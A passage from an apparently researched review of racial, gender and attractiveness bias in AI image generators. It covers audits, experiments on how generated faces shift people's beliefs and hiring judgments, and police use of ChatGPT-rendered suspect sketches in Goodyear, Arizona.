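DeepFace's errors could account for much of Gupta and Brown's result. It classified about 23% of the people in their Stable Diffusion 2.1 images as women. If it missed women as often as it did in Doh and colleagues' study, the true share would be about 44%. Applying the error rate for Stable Diffusion 3.5 to version 3 Medium would raise that model's share from 30% to about 39%, so the newer model would no longer look better than the older one.

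Gupta and Brown checked 50 images by hand, and DeepFace agreed with the reviewer on 48 of them. Two errors in 50 are compatible with an error rate of up to about 14%. Even if the rate were that high and every error were a woman counted as a man, men would still make up about 62% of the images. Men are therefore probably the majority, though the size of that majority is uncertain, and the seven-point difference between the oldest and newest versions could come from classifier errors.

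DeepFace may also explain why two studies disagree about the gender of nurses in the images. Bianchi and colleagues found only women, while Gupta and Brown counted 35–42% men in every version. *Exposing Blindspots* (2025), a small test of several more recent models, also found that nurses and librarians were mostly women, CEOs and developers mostly men, and teachers close to evenly split. It used only ten images per job and model.

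### Other models and another language

In June 2026 a German team, Klassert, Ulges and Fu, published *BAFIS*, a broader comparison of five models. They generated 21,140 images of 151 occupations from English and German prompts and labelled them with the FairFace classifier. DALL·E 3 produced about as many men as women. FLUX.1-dev, a 2024 model from Black Forest Labs, produced more women than men. Men made up more than 55% of the people generated by each of the other three models, Midjourney v6.1, Playground v2.5 and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium.

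The totals are nearly even, but the share of women differs between jobs. For English prompts, the five models together drew 72% women in healthcare and social services and 14% in construction and maintenance. Klassert and colleagues compared the images with German employment statistics and did not find that the models exaggerated the real imbalance. In technical jobs, every model except Playground v2.5 drew a smaller majority of men than the statistics show. This comparison is rough because they had to match 151 occupations to a handful of broad sectors.

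With Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, 68% of the faces were white when the prompts were in English and 97% when they were in German. DALL·E 3's share hardly changed, from 43% in English to 46% in German, probably because it automatically rewrites prompts and translates German ones into English.

German prompts also affected the gender of the people shown. The usual word for an accountant, "Buchhalter", is grammatically masculine and can mean any accountant or only a male one. With such words, Playground v2.5 and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium generated more than 80% men, but a model may generate a man for "Buchhalter" because of the word's male-only meaning.

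*Exploring Bias in over 100 Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2025), the widest survey, covers 103 models. It reports only marginal improvement in Stable Diffusion from version 1.1 to version 3.5, and more bias in models built for art and animation. Its bias score also counts how often a model omits something the prompt asked for or adds something the prompt didn't ask for, so the score is at best an indirect measure of racial and gender stereotypes.

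### People with no stated job

Early tests found that image generators defaulted to men when given neutral prompts. Ghosh and Caliskan (2023), in *'Person' == Light-skinned, Western Man, and Sexualization of Women of Color*, compared images from Stable Diffusion 2.1 using cosine similarity, where 1 means a near-perfect match. Images of "a person" scored 0.64 against images of "a man", 0.59 against "a woman" and 0.41 against "a person of nonbinary gender". The "person" images also resembled images of people from Europe (0.71) far more than those of people from Africa or Asia (just over 0.4).

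The difference between men and women in that test was small. Current commercial models favor one gender much more strongly, though not all favor the same one. Balestrio gave two models the same four neutral prompts and generated 400 images per prompt with each model, 3,200 in all. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image drew 93.7% women, while GPT Image 1.5 drew 70.6% men.

| Prompt | Women, GPT Image 1.5 | Women, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image |
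|---|---|---|
| "a human being" | 0.8% | 86.5% |
| "an individual" | 8.0% | 89.8% |
| "a person" | 36.2% | 99.0% |
| "someone" | 72.5% | 99.5% |

Balestrio also used DeepFace, which tends to misclassify women as men. This error is unlikely to have inflated the share of women in Gemini's images, but it may have exaggerated the male majority in those from GPT Image 1.5.

DeepFace labelled 96–97% of the people in both models' images as white. It found no Black or Asian people in Gemini's 1,600 images, and in GPT Image 1.5's it found 38 Black people, six Asian people and no Middle Eastern people. When AlDahoul and colleagues asked SDXL, an older model, for "a person", only 47% of the people it generated were white. The classifiers differ, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of almost 50 percentage points.

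Both models also drew young adults. The average estimated age was 26.5 for Gemini and 31.7 for GPT Image 1.5.

Balestrio suggests that Google may have overcorrected for the male bias in older models, but a developer trying to diversify the images would presumably have changed race as well. FLUX.1-dev and FLUX.2 also produce more women than men in some tests, so a female default may also have other causes, perhaps the preferences of the users whose ratings developers train on. Nobody outside Google can currently tell which explanation is right.

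### Places, jobs and surnames

Race in America is correlated with where people live, their occupations and their surnames. Courts and agencies there have long used such facts as proxies for race when they investigate discrimination in hiring, lending and voting. Mucher and colleagues adopted this approach for their audit. They wrote prompts for 50 places, 50 occupations and 50 surnames, such as "a person from Baltimore", and generated 100 images for each prompt with three models. They used census figures as the comparison distribution for every prompt.

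The table gives the average total variation distance. A distance of 0.31 means that 31% of the images would have to show someone of a different race to match the census.

| Prompts | Flux Schnell | Imagen 4 Fast | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| Occupations | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.42 |
| Surnames | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.52 |
| All | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.45 |

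All three models drew too few Black people. Google's Imagen 4 Fast drew 172 in about 15,000 images, and it fell short of the census share of Black people for every prompt where that share was above 5%. In its images of occupations, the share of white people was also 20 percentage points too high.

Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo was furthest from the census for a different reason. It drew too few white people and often too many Asian people, for instance among CEOs and actors. Mucher and colleagues point out that its racial mix looks more like the world's population than America's. It also had the widest range of skin tones of the three models.

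All three models came close to the census for surnames that clearly indicate an origin, staying within 0.1 of it for "Schmidt", "Chen" and "Kim". They drew too few Black people for "Charles", although a large share of people with that surname are Black.

"Software developer" was one of the better results, with a combined distance of 0.25 for the three models. The 99% that Bianchi and colleagues reported, compared with 56% in the workforce, would be a distance of at least 0.43 for a single model. This is decent evidence that racial stereotyping in pictures of this job has declined since 2022, though the models and classifiers differ. All the distances are less precise than they look in the table, because the classifier labels more people Hispanic than human raters do.

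### Why the audits disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from how prompts are worded. Gupta and Brown used five wordings for each job and measured how much the share of men varied between them. The standard deviation was 9.6 percentage points in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 13.3 in version 3 Medium, and they conclude that newer models are more sensitive to phrasing. But they made only 20 images per wording, so much of this variation is noise, since chance alone would produce about 11 points for a job whose images are half men and about 5 for one whose images are 95% men. The swings between near-synonyms in GPT Image 1.5 are far more convincing, because Balestrio made 400 images for each wording.

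Audits of the same commercial model can also conflict. In *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* (2025), DALL·E 3 drew mostly Asian people when the prompt for an occupation named no race. Klassert and colleagues, using English prompts, found that 17% of the people it drew were Asian and 43% were white. The two audits used different prompts and occupations. OpenAI's hidden rewriting of prompts may also have differed, since the company can change it at any time. An audit of such a service therefore describes only how it behaved on the days it was tested. None of the audits in this section covers ChatGPT Images 2.5, a more recent model from OpenAI.

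The results also depend on which workforce figures the images are compared with. Gupta and Brown found large gaps between Stable Diffusion 3 Medium's images and American workforce figures, while Klassert and colleagues, who tested the same model among others, found no exaggeration compared with German figures. Both teams found mostly men in images of technical jobs and mostly white people overall. Their conclusions about exaggeration differ partly because they used figures from different countries and studied different sets of jobs.

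### Sexualised pictures of women

Ghosh and Caliskan came across this problem by accident. While they were generating women from various countries with Stable Diffusion 2.1, its safety filter kept replacing images with black squares. They then ran the images that did appear through a program that estimates how sexually explicit a picture is. It gives each image a "sexy" score from 0 to 1. They made 50 images per prompt, and these are some of the averages:

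| Prompt | Average "sexy" score |
|---|---|
| Woman from Venezuela | 0.77 |
| Woman from Colombia | 0.73 |
| Woman from Peru | 0.63 |
| Woman from Mexico | 0.62 |
| Woman from India | 0.39 |
| Woman from the USA | 0.32 |
| Woman from Egypt | 0.28 |
| Woman from the UK | 0.16 |
| Woman from Ethiopia | 0.14 |
| Woman from Japan | 0.13 |

Prompts for men averaged 0.04. Latin American women scored far higher than any other group. Indian women scored only slightly above American women and Egyptian women slightly below American women, while Ethiopian and Japanese women had the lowest scores in the table. These scores support a narrower claim than Ghosh and Caliskan's description of the pattern as the sexualisation of women of colour.

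Such detectors tend to flag women more readily than men, which weakens the comparison between women and men but does not explain the differences between countries. If the detector had reacted to dark skin, Ethiopian women would have scored high, but they did not. Ghosh and Caliskan also looked at the pictures. Although every prompt asked for the same "front-facing photo", most images of American and European women were headshots, while many images of Latin American women emphasised their breasts and hips. Black squares had already replaced 17 of the 150 images for Colombia, Venezuela and Peru, so the true scores for those countries would be higher.

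The training data are a likely cause. Doh and colleagues cite a 2022 Bloomberg report that 20% of the captions for "Latina" in Stable Diffusion's training data contained explicit terms.

Later tests have repeated only parts of this work. Doh and colleagues found that the same kind of detector flagged images of women more often than images of men in both Stable Diffusion 2.1 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Women also appeared with more bare skin than men in both versions, whatever trait the prompt named. When the prompt named no trait, the newer version's images of women were more similar to images of "attractive" women than the older version's were. People of both genders also looked younger in the newer version.

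In *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet* (2025), by contrast, human judges rated images of women from neutral prompts as less sexualised than the other groups of images, including those of men. Prompts with negative descriptions produced more sexualised images of both women and men. The detector's bias against women may explain part of the difference between the two studies, but they also used different prompts.

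Doh and colleagues tested only Asian, Black and White people, so their work does not show whether newer models still sexualise Latin American women.

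## How seeing generated faces changes what people believe and decide

In several experiments since 2024, people gave more stereotyped answers about a group after looking at stereotyped AI-generated pictures of it. The effects were mostly small, and few studies followed participants beyond a single session. Evidence that the pictures change broader attitudes is weak. One 2026 experiment found an effect on hiring decisions, though its cause is uncertain.

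### Six pictures and one estimate

AlDahoul and colleagues ran four studies, registering their plan before collecting data. American participants looked at six faces, answered questions about each one and then estimated a percentage. Some saw stereotyped images from SDXL, and others saw varied images from versions the team had corrected. For each question, another 135 people gave an estimate without seeing any pictures.

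| Percentage to estimate | Stereotyped set | Varied set | Effect of stereotyped set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chefs, dietitians or journalists who are White | Six White people | One person of each race | None detected |
| Accountants, mathematical scientists or tailors who are men | Six men | Three men, three women | Higher estimates |
| Middle Eastern men who have beards | Six bearded men | Varying facial hair | Higher estimates |
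| Middle Eastern women who wear a head covering | Six with a head covering | Three with, three without | Higher estimates |

The varied sets lowered the estimates for all four questions, again compared with people who had seen no pictures.

The task may have produced some of this effect. Participants had to state the race of each face before estimating how many chefs were White, and describe each man's facial hair before estimating how many Middle Eastern men had beards. Someone who has just written "beard" six times may guess what the researchers expect, or may simply have beards in mind. Participants also gave their estimates right after seeing the pictures, so the studies do not show whether they would have answered differently the next day.

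### Is a lower estimate more accurate?

AlDahoul and colleagues describe the lower estimates as less biased, but a lower estimate is only better if people started too high. People who shared the usual stereotype probably did overestimate the share of men among accountants, because women hold more than half of accounting jobs in the United States. Seeing six pictures, three of them of men, would then move their estimates closer to the truth.

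For race, it is harder to tell whether varied images make people's guesses more accurate. Most American dietitians and journalists are White, but each varied set included only one White person. Suppose that 75% of a profession is White and that people who see no pictures guess 65%. If the varied set lowers their guess to 55%, they are wrong by 20 points instead of 10. If they had guessed 90%, the same 10-point drop would have made them more accurate.

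The questions about Middle Eastern people have no obvious correct answer, because they didn't specify a country and the share of women who cover their hair differs greatly between countries such as Iran and Lebanon. Pictures that show some variety are surely a better guide to such a large region than six near-copies of one person, but that is a judgment about the pictures and the estimates don't establish it.

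The four studies are therefore good evidence that seeing a few generated faces can change what people say about a group, but much weaker evidence that varied pictures make people better informed.

### Three hundred financial managers

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) showed participants photographs of six real people on each of 100 trials and asked them to click on the person most likely to be a financial manager. Each set showed a White man and woman, an Asian man and woman, and a Black man and woman.

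Half of the 100 participants then watched portraits of financial managers generated by Stable Diffusion 2.1. They saw 100 sets of three portraits, each set for 1.5 seconds. White men made up 85% of the portraits. The other half of the participants watched abstract patterns. Everyone then made the same 100 choices again.

| Share of choices that went to White men | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Saw generated financial managers | 32.4% | 38.2% |
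| Saw abstract patterns | 28.4% | 27.3% |

The change differed between the groups by about seven percentage points, though given the margin of error the difference could be anywhere from 1 to 13 points. This is a difference of 0.46 standard deviations, which researchers would call a small to medium effect. Glickman and Sharot found the same result in a follow-up with a slightly different task.

This design avoids one problem with the estimates, because nobody had to describe the race or gender of the portraits. But few people see 300 portraits of one profession within minutes, and participants who make the same choice before and after may guess the study's purpose. Their choices also had no consequences for anybody. Glickman and Sharot did not test how long the effect lasts.

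It is also unclear whether participants chose correctly. Glickman and Sharot note that men hold only 44.3% of financial manager jobs in the United States, and they estimate from demographic data that the White man is not the correct choice, though they say the question has no definitive answer. The 38% figure can't be compared directly with the workforce, because participants picked the most likely of six people and did not estimate each group's share of the jobs.

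### Pictures compared with text

Stereotypes also appear in writing, so it matters whether pictures have a stronger effect than words. Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Online images amplify gender bias*, using ordinary search results instead of generated images. They recruited a nationally representative American sample, and 423 people completed the task. Participants searched for 22 occupations in either Google Images or Google News and uploaded a picture or description of each one. A control group searched for unrelated things instead, such as apples and guitars. All participants then rated which gender they associated with each occupation, from −1 (female) to 1 (male).

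The researchers measured how far each rating was from zero in either direction. Ratings from people who had searched for pictures were 0.06 further from zero than ratings from people who had searched for text. The text group did not differ from the control group. If the scale is read as a share of men, 0.06 equals three percentage points. The difference was much larger for some occupations. For example, the average rating for "model" was −0.32 after text searches and −0.62 after picture searches.

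One reason is that a writer can mention "the doctor" without giving a gender, while a photograph or generated image of a doctor almost always shows one. This does not fully explain the effect, because even when the uploaded material indicated a gender, participants who uploaded pictures gave stronger ratings (0.41) than those who uploaded text (0.35).

Like Gupta and Brown's stereotype score, this measure counts any move away from equal shares as more bias, even a move towards the real workforce figure, so a stronger association is not always a mistaken one. The experiment repeated an earlier one by the same team, with similar results, so the difference between pictures and text is fairly reliable. Applying this finding to generated images is an inference, though a reasonable one.

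Guilbeault and colleagues also found some evidence that the effect lasts. They gave participants an implicit association test, in which people sort words into categories as fast as they can. People who associate men with science sort faster when words for both share a key. Three days later, the participants who had searched for pictures still associated men with science and women with the arts more strongly than the control group did. However, they did not differ significantly from the text group even on the first day, and the researchers call their results from this test only suggestive, partly because psychologists dispute its reliability.

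Generated faces might stay in people's memory longer than photographs. *Recognition of real and artificial intelligence-generated faces* describes a memory test in which people recognised generated faces better than real ones. But people can remember a face without retaining a stereotype.

### An experiment that found no increase

Sim, Brigham and colleagues (2025), in *Biased AI Outputs Can Impact Humans’ Implicit Bias*, got a different result with generated images. In three studies with 1,881 Americans, participants tried out what they believed was a new image generator. They chose prompts for 12 occupations, half stereotypically male and half stereotypically female, and saw four SDXL images for each. The researchers controlled how many of the four fitted the stereotype. A comparison group saw only images of objects, such as books.

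Participants then took an implicit association test of the stereotype that men are more brilliant than women. The score is the difference in average sorting time between the two ways of pairing the words, divided by the standard deviation of the person's times. Zero means no association, and a positive score means the person links brilliance with men.

| Images shown for each occupation | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
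|---|---|---|---|
| None, objects only | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Four that fit the stereotype | 0.18 | | |
| Three that fit, one that does not | 0.15 | | |
| Two women and two men | 0.22 | | 0.17 |
| Four that reverse the stereotype | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| No generator at all | | 0.18 | |

Stereotyped images did not raise the score. With about 165 people per group, the study could have missed a small increase, but the margin of error for the fully stereotyped set rules out an increase above 0.16 standard deviations.

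Images that reversed the stereotype, such as four female physicists, clearly lowered the score in Study 1. In Study 2 the reduction was significant only when compared with people who had used no generator, and in Study 3 it disappeared. Sim and colleagues suggest that participants in Study 3 may have been tired of news about diversity, because they took part in February 2025, shortly after the presidential inauguration. A simpler explanation is that the first result was partly due to chance. Averaged over the three studies, the reversed images lowered the score by about 0.04 compared with images of objects, which is within the margin of error.

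Participants' stated beliefs about gender and brilliance did not change. More frequent users of image generators held more sexist views, but this correlation doesn't show that the generators caused those views.

These results don't contradict those of AlDahoul and colleagues or Glickman and Sharot, who asked about what the pictures showed, such as how many accountants are men or who looks like a financial manager. Sim and colleagues asked whether pictures of physicists and nurses change a more general idea about men and women. People may also have already seen so many male engineers that a few more make no difference. So far, there is decent evidence that generated images shift beliefs about what they depict, but weak evidence that they shift broader attitudes.

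Most participants in Study 3 wanted image generators to show either the real proportions of men and women in each job (44%) or equal numbers (32%). Only 4% chose images that go against the stereotype.

### Who gets an attractive face

A generator can also treat groups unequally by making some of them better-looking than others. In *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, Alvero, Dennison and colleagues (2026) tested this in 27 generators released between 2022 and 2026. Their prompts combined 14 racial, ethnic and national labels with two sexes and eight jobs, such as "a Nigerian female doctor", and never mentioned looks. Some further prompts left out one of these terms. The researchers collected 51,300 faces in all and compared them with 89,435 photographs of real people.

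Three computer models scored every face for attractiveness. One was trained on ratings that observers in China gave to Asian and White faces, another on ratings of a multi-ethnic set of faces, and the third on celebrity photographs with labels such as "attractive".

The three models differed on which group they ranked highest. The model trained on Chinese ratings put faces from "White" prompts first, and the multi-ethnic one put Korean faces first. But all three ranked Ethiopian, Black and Nigerian faces in the bottom three, with Nigerian faces last. The two models built to rate attractiveness scored White faces higher than Black faces for each of the 27 generators.

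Software biased toward White faces would produce such a ranking even if the generators had no racial bias. Alvero and colleagues therefore ran the same models on photographs, where the gap between White and Black faces was half as large or smaller. They also compared the scores of generated faces with those of photographs of the same race, and White faces gained more than Black faces on all three models. This comparison cancels out any fixed bonus for White faces, but, as they acknowledge, the software may still respond less to whatever makes a Black face attractive. This is a real concern for the model trained on Chinese ratings, because that training included no Black faces.

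Skin tone alone does not explain the ranking. When the team adjusted for perceived age, skin lightness, facial fat, image blur and 38 other features such as make-up, 77% to 99% of the gap remained on the two main models. The gap vanished on the celebrity model, but those 38 features came from that same model and may already reflect its attractiveness score.

A group of 550 American adults also rated the looks of the people in 1,374 of the images from 1 to 7. Photographs averaged 3.10. Generated faces averaged 0.34 to 2.06 points higher for each of the 23 generators with enough rated images, and they also scored higher within each of six broad racial groups. The software's scores agreed only moderately with these ratings. The finding that generated people look better than real ones is therefore solid, at least by American standards, but the exact racial ranking depends more on the software.

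### A hiring experiment

Alvero and colleagues then tested whether attractive generated faces affect how people judge real candidates. They asked 570 American adults to evaluate applicants for a customer service job. Each participant rated four applicants, then 20 more, each with a written profile and a face but no name. Twelve of the 20 were the same for everyone and had photographs of real people. The other eight had ordinary photographs, retouched versions of those photographs, or AI-generated faces, depending on the participant's group. The written qualifications were identical in all three groups.

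Participants who saw the generated faces advanced 72.5% of the twelve real candidates to an interview, compared with 77.4% for those who saw ordinary photographs and 78.2% for those who saw retouched photographs. That is about 8.7 candidates per participant in the generated-face group and 9.3 in the ordinary-photograph group. Participants in the generated-face group also rated the real candidates 0.15 points lower for hireability and 0.17 points lower for trustworthiness, on scales from 1 to 7.

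Candidates with AI-generated faces were rated slightly higher than candidates with ordinary photographs, by 0.16 points for hireability and 0.13 for trustworthiness. This makes it less likely that participants disliked the artificial faces and became suspicious of everyone.

The experiment did not isolate the effect of attractiveness, so it cannot confirm the obvious explanation, that ordinary faces look worse in contrast to beautiful ones. The generated faces also looked smoother and more polished, and the researchers did not match them to the photographs by race or ethnicity. Retouching raised attractiveness by only 0.127 points on the main computer model's five-point scale, so we can learn little from the lack of an effect from retouched photographs. Any contrast effect should also be strongest straight after an AI face. The researchers found no sign of this, but their test may have been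 too weak to detect it.

The generated faces were also unusually attractive. The researchers picked eight with an average human rating of 5.75, while the real faces these replaced averaged 2.99. The highest-rated generator in the audit averaged only 5.16, so ordinary output would probably have a smaller effect, if any.

The statistical evidence is moderate. Chance alone would produce a difference this large about one time in 25 for interviews and hireability, and less than one time in 100 for trustworthiness. The planned analysis of the interview decisions failed for technical reasons, so the team used another method. A replication with typical generated faces would be more useful than further analysis of these data.

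The experiment is still important because it measured a decision about real people, although participants knew that nobody's job depended on it. It doesn't show racial discrimination, because the reported drop is an average over all twelve candidates and the test didn't use the racial ranking from the audit.

### Whether an AI label weakens the effect

The experiments give little reason to expect that labelling images as AI-generated would reduce their influence. AlDahoul and colleagues told some participants that AI had made the images and others that an artist had, and the two groups' estimates did not differ significantly. They chose sample sizes to detect a medium-sized effect, so they could have missed a small one. More importantly, an artist's picture is also invented, so the comparison does not show whether people are influenced more by images they take to be photographs, which is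 the usual worry about unlabelled images.

Glickman and Sharot told everyone in the exposure group that Stable Diffusion had generated the images of financial managers, but their choices still shifted. In another of their experiments, the AI label increased the influence of biased answers. Participants judged whether a group of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw the answer of an AI system biased towards "sad". After several rounds, they answered "sad" 61% of the time when they knew the answers came from AI, but only 55% when the researchers had attributed the same answers to a person. The correct figure was 50%. However, people may trust a machine more on a task with a right answer, so the label may not have the same effect with portraits.

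In *Perceptions of AI-generated profile pictures* (2026), 817 American adults rated AI-generated portraits as higher in quality than professional photographs of the same people, but disclosing the use of AI lowered the ratings. Even if a label makes viewers think less of a picture, they may still absorb the stereotype in it.

Labels that identify the stereotype may work better than labels that identify the technology. *Stereotypes in Artificial Intelligence-Generated Content* (Gao, Xia and Zhong, 2025) reports five preregistered experiments on how 2,994 American adults chose images. Participants were more likely to pick a stereotyped picture when the options included more of them. Making participants aware of the stereotypes did not change their choices when a stereotype seemed harmless, but could lead them to correct themselves when it seemed harmful. A warning might therefore stop an editor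 from choosing a stereotyped image of a terrorist but not one of a nurse.

### Guilt and threat

The experiments described so far concern jobs, beards, head coverings and looks. No published experiment appears to have shown people AI-generated images of criminals or terrorists and then measured whether they see other people as more threatening or more likely to be guilty. For policing and the courts, this is the most important gap in the evidence.

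In the closest study, *Looking more criminal* (2023), participants saw computer-generated Black and White faces that looked more or less criminal, with descriptions of violent or nonviolent crimes, and made the kinds of judgments a legal case requires. Like other research on defendants' faces, the study examines how a person's own face affects their treatment. It does not show whether many generated pictures of Black criminals would harm a Black defendant who is not in them. Research on race in crime news is closer to that question, but its pictures did not come from image generators.

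The hiring experiment offers a workable design. Researchers could show one group the "criminal" images that a generator produces by default, another group a racially varied set, and a third group images without people. All participants would then judge the same unrelated suspects, some Black and some White, on identical evidence, and would do so again a few weeks later.

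## Police pictures of suspects made with image generators

In 2025, police in Goodyear, Arizona, twice used ChatGPT to make a sketch of a suspect look like a photograph. The first picture brought in many tips, but by December 2025 neither had led to an arrest. No wrongful arrest has come to light either. The model has to fill in whatever the witness did not see or no longer remembers, and the main risk is that viewers can't tell these added details from the remembered ones. Generated faces look more promising in photo line-ups, where they can replace the photographs of innocent people that police place next to the suspect's.

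### Two cases in Goodyear

The first case was an attempted kidnapping in April 2025. Around noon, a man grabbed a 14-year-old girl by the arm near an elementary school and tried to pull her away, according to Forensic Magazine's *Police Use AI to Generate Image of Suspect Based off Witness Statements*. She escaped, and the police published a picture of a white man with a thick brown moustache, a hoodie and glasses pushed up on his forehead. In late November, after a shooting, they published a picture of a middle-aged man in a hoodie and a beanie.

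Officer Mike Bonasera, the department's sketch artist, made both pictures. He interviews the witness, draws the face by hand and gives the drawing to ChatGPT, which returns a lifelike version. Clark reports in *Goodyear PD uses AI for suspect sketches* that Bonasera then tells ChatGPT to make changes, such as making the man older or his chin wider, and shows the witness the result until the witness says "that's the guy".

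When Goodyear police use ChatGPT for a suspect sketch, it starts from a drawing, then produces and revises the face that the witness approves. A police spokesperson quoted in Phoenix New Times' *Goodyear police are using AI for suspect sketches. Experts have doubts* understates this role by saying that AI "just sharpens the final product".

Both pictures carried a note that AI had generated them and that the image "does not depict a real person". The note should stop people from mistaking the picture for a photograph, but it doesn't show which features the witness remembered.

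Bonasera uses ChatGPT mainly because most people now ignore pencil drawings, he says in PetaPixel's *Arizona Police Department Start Releasing AI-Generated Image of Suspects* (2025). He also finds that witnesses describe a face more precisely when they can see each change immediately. The man in the November picture looks surprised because the witness kept mentioning that expression.

Before using the method on open cases, Bonasera tried it on sketches of people the police had since arrested. The results impressed the police chief and the county attorney, according to Gov1's *Ariz. PD uses AI to enhance suspect sketches*. This is weak evidence that the method works, because Bonasera already knew whom each picture should resemble, and sketches of people who were later caught may be better than average. He also demonstrated the method on a drawing of Clark by schoolchildren, but they had worked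 from a photograph rather than from memory of a stranger.

In a better test, researchers would show volunteers a stranger and, a few days later, make both a drawing and a generated face from each volunteer's description. People who know the stranger would then try to name him from one of the pictures, and the researchers would count wrong names as well as right ones.

The April picture led to a "deluge of tips", Bonasera says in *Ariz. Police Department Using Artificial Intelligence-Generated Images to Help Catch Suspects* (2025). Novelty may explain some of that attention, since news outlets covered the picture itself. Wrong tips take up detectives' time and may bring them to an innocent man's door. The lack of arrests is weak evidence against the method, because two cases are too few to compare with Bonasera's ordinary sketches. The department says it uses the pictures only to find leads,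 not as grounds for arrest.

The Goodyear pictures are not evidence of racial skew, because one shows a white man and, without the witnesses' full descriptions, nobody can check which details the model added. Phoenix New Times noticed that the man in the April picture looked much like an AI-generated action figure of Bonasera that the department had posted a day earlier. ChatGPT may have a standard way of drawing a white man with a moustache, but the resemblance could also be a coincidence.

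### From a few details to a whole face

Suppose a witness sees a robber for a few seconds on a dark street. She remembers a man of about 30 with short dark hair, an average build and a grey hoodie. She couldn't make out his race, so she doesn't mention it. A pencil drawing can leave the skin blank, but a lifelike face needs a skin colour, an eye colour, a skin texture and a particular nose and mouth. The image generator fills in whatever the drawing and the description don't specify.

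It is hard to predict which race ChatGPT would choose for a suspect if the request didn't specify one. OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 drew almost only white people when Balestrio gave it neutral prompts, while SDXL drew mostly Black people for "criminal". No published audit appears to show how OpenAI's models respond to requests that mention a crime but not race.

Drawing the suspect as either Black or white could do harm. Suppose that 1,000 men in the area fit the witness's description and each is equally likely to be the robber. Of these men, 700 are white, 200 are Hispanic and 100 are Black. If the model draws a Black man, most tips will probably concern the 100 Black men, although there is a 90% chance that the robber is not one of them. The police may then visit those men without any evidence against them. If the model draws a white man, there is a 30% chance that the tips will point to the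 wrong group, and someone who knows a Hispanic man with a grey hoodie may not call.

The witness's approval protects against only some of these errors. If she saw that the robber was Black, she would reject a white face. But if she never saw his skin, she may accept whichever face the model generates, because neither a Black face nor a white one would contradict her memory.

Small errors are harder to notice and can add up. Nathan Wessler of the American Civil Liberties Union worries less about a picture that is obviously wrong than about one with "six subtle differences". If a model guesses six features and has an 80% chance of getting each one right, the chance that all six are right is $0.8^6$, or about 26%. Even at 90% per feature, it is only 53%. (These figures are invented, and they treat the guesses as independent.)

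A realistic picture also hides how much of it is guesswork. Brandon Garrett, a law professor at Duke University, considers a sketch's roughness an advantage because it does not suggest certainty. Someone who sees a rough drawing of a cousin may think "that could be him", but may dismiss a sharp picture because the nose is wrong. Bonasera has acknowledged that a lifelike image could make the police seem more certain than they are. No published experiment appears to have measured this effect, so the risk is plausible but undocumented.

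A description that does name a race can cause another problem. AlDahoul and colleagues found that SDXL gave Middle Eastern men much the same bearded face. A police picture from a model that did this would show a typical member of the group more than the suspect, and would fit many innocent men. Bryan Schwartz, a law professor at the University of Arizona, notes in Wilkins's *Police Admit They’re Using ChatGPT to Generate “Sketches” of Suspects* that some early generators were much better at white faces than at others.

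### The witness's memory

The picture may also change what the witness remembers. In Goodyear, a witness looks at a series of lifelike faces and settles on one. Weeks later, she may remember that face instead of the man she saw.

Suppose a neighbour reports a man because he looks like the picture, the police put his photograph in a line-up, and the witness picks him. The tip and the identification may both come from the same generated face, even though they look like separate pieces of evidence.

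Even without AI, an eyewitness can confidently identify the wrong person. SmarterArticles' *Too Average to Be Real* (2026) recounts the case of Jennifer Thompson, who tried to memorise her attacker's face during a rape in 1984. She picked Ronald Cotton from a set of photographs and again from a live line-up, and told the court she was certain. Cotton spent more than ten years in prison before DNA testing cleared him and implicated Bobby Poole. Thompson had seen Poole in court in 1987 and had said he was not the man. The case does not show how often a generated picture would cause such a mistake.

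Image generators may also help witnesses. People usually recognise a face more easily than they can describe one, so seeing several versions may bring out details that an interview would miss. Some police software already asks witnesses to choose among whole faces. Studies have had mixed results on whether making an ordinary composite picture harms later recognition, and no published study appears to have tested lifelike pictures from ChatGPT. Until one does, police could at least write down the witness's first description and keep every version of the picture, so that others can later see what changed.

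### Other attempts

In 2022, the police in Edmonton, Canada, published a picture of a Black suspect's face, which the company Parabon NanoLabs had predicted from DNA. DNA does not reveal age or weight, so the picture showed him at 25 with an average build, according to a police statement quoted in Futurism's *Cops Upload Image of Suspect Generated From DNA* (2022). The police withdrew the picture after heavy criticism. Enyinnah Okere, the official responsible, wrote that he had not adequately considered how broadly the picture could characterise the city's Black community.

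Parabon worked from DNA, not a written prompt, so this case is not evidence that an image generator's stereotypes made the suspect appear Black. DNA can indicate ancestry but reveals little about the shape of an individual face, so the picture could resemble many uninvolved men. The Edmonton police did at least disclose two of the default values, while ChatGPT does not list the details it makes up. Garrett is more concerned about faces predicted from DNA than about Goodyear's pictures, which start from what a witness saw.

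Also in 2022, two developers built a prototype called Forensic Sketch AI-rtist during a hackathon. It used DALL·E 2, an earlier OpenAI image generator, to produce a realistic face from a user's description, and the developers hoped to save the two to three hours that a drawing takes. Xiang (2023), in *Developers Created AI to Generate Police Sketches. Experts Are Horrified*, reported that the prototype had no users yet and that the developers planned to approach police departments for test data. Bonasera's drawing sets the main proportions of a face before ChatGPT receives it, but a program that starts from words leaves the model to choose those too. Researchers told Xiang that witnesses' descriptions may already contain racial and gender biases, which the program could make worse.

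Schwartz said in December 2025 that he knew of no other American police department that used AI to create pictures of suspects. Other agencies have published altered photographs. Weston (2026) reports in *Martin County Sheriff's Office will no longer use artificial intelligence* that a sheriff's office in North Carolina took down an AI-altered image it had posted after a break-in at a speedway. The sheriff then ended the practice.

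In Utah, the Washington County Sheriff's Office shared an image of a suspect that Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, had supposedly made clearer. PolitiFact found that Grok had drawn a different person and had turned the American flag on his shirt into a patch of random shapes. The office later edited its post. Grok invented these details even though it was working from a photograph, which contains far more information than a sketch.

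### Face recognition on an invented face

A generated picture becomes more dangerous if police run it through face-recognition software. The software ranks the photographs in a database by how similar they are to the face in the picture, so some photograph will rank first even if the face belongs to nobody.

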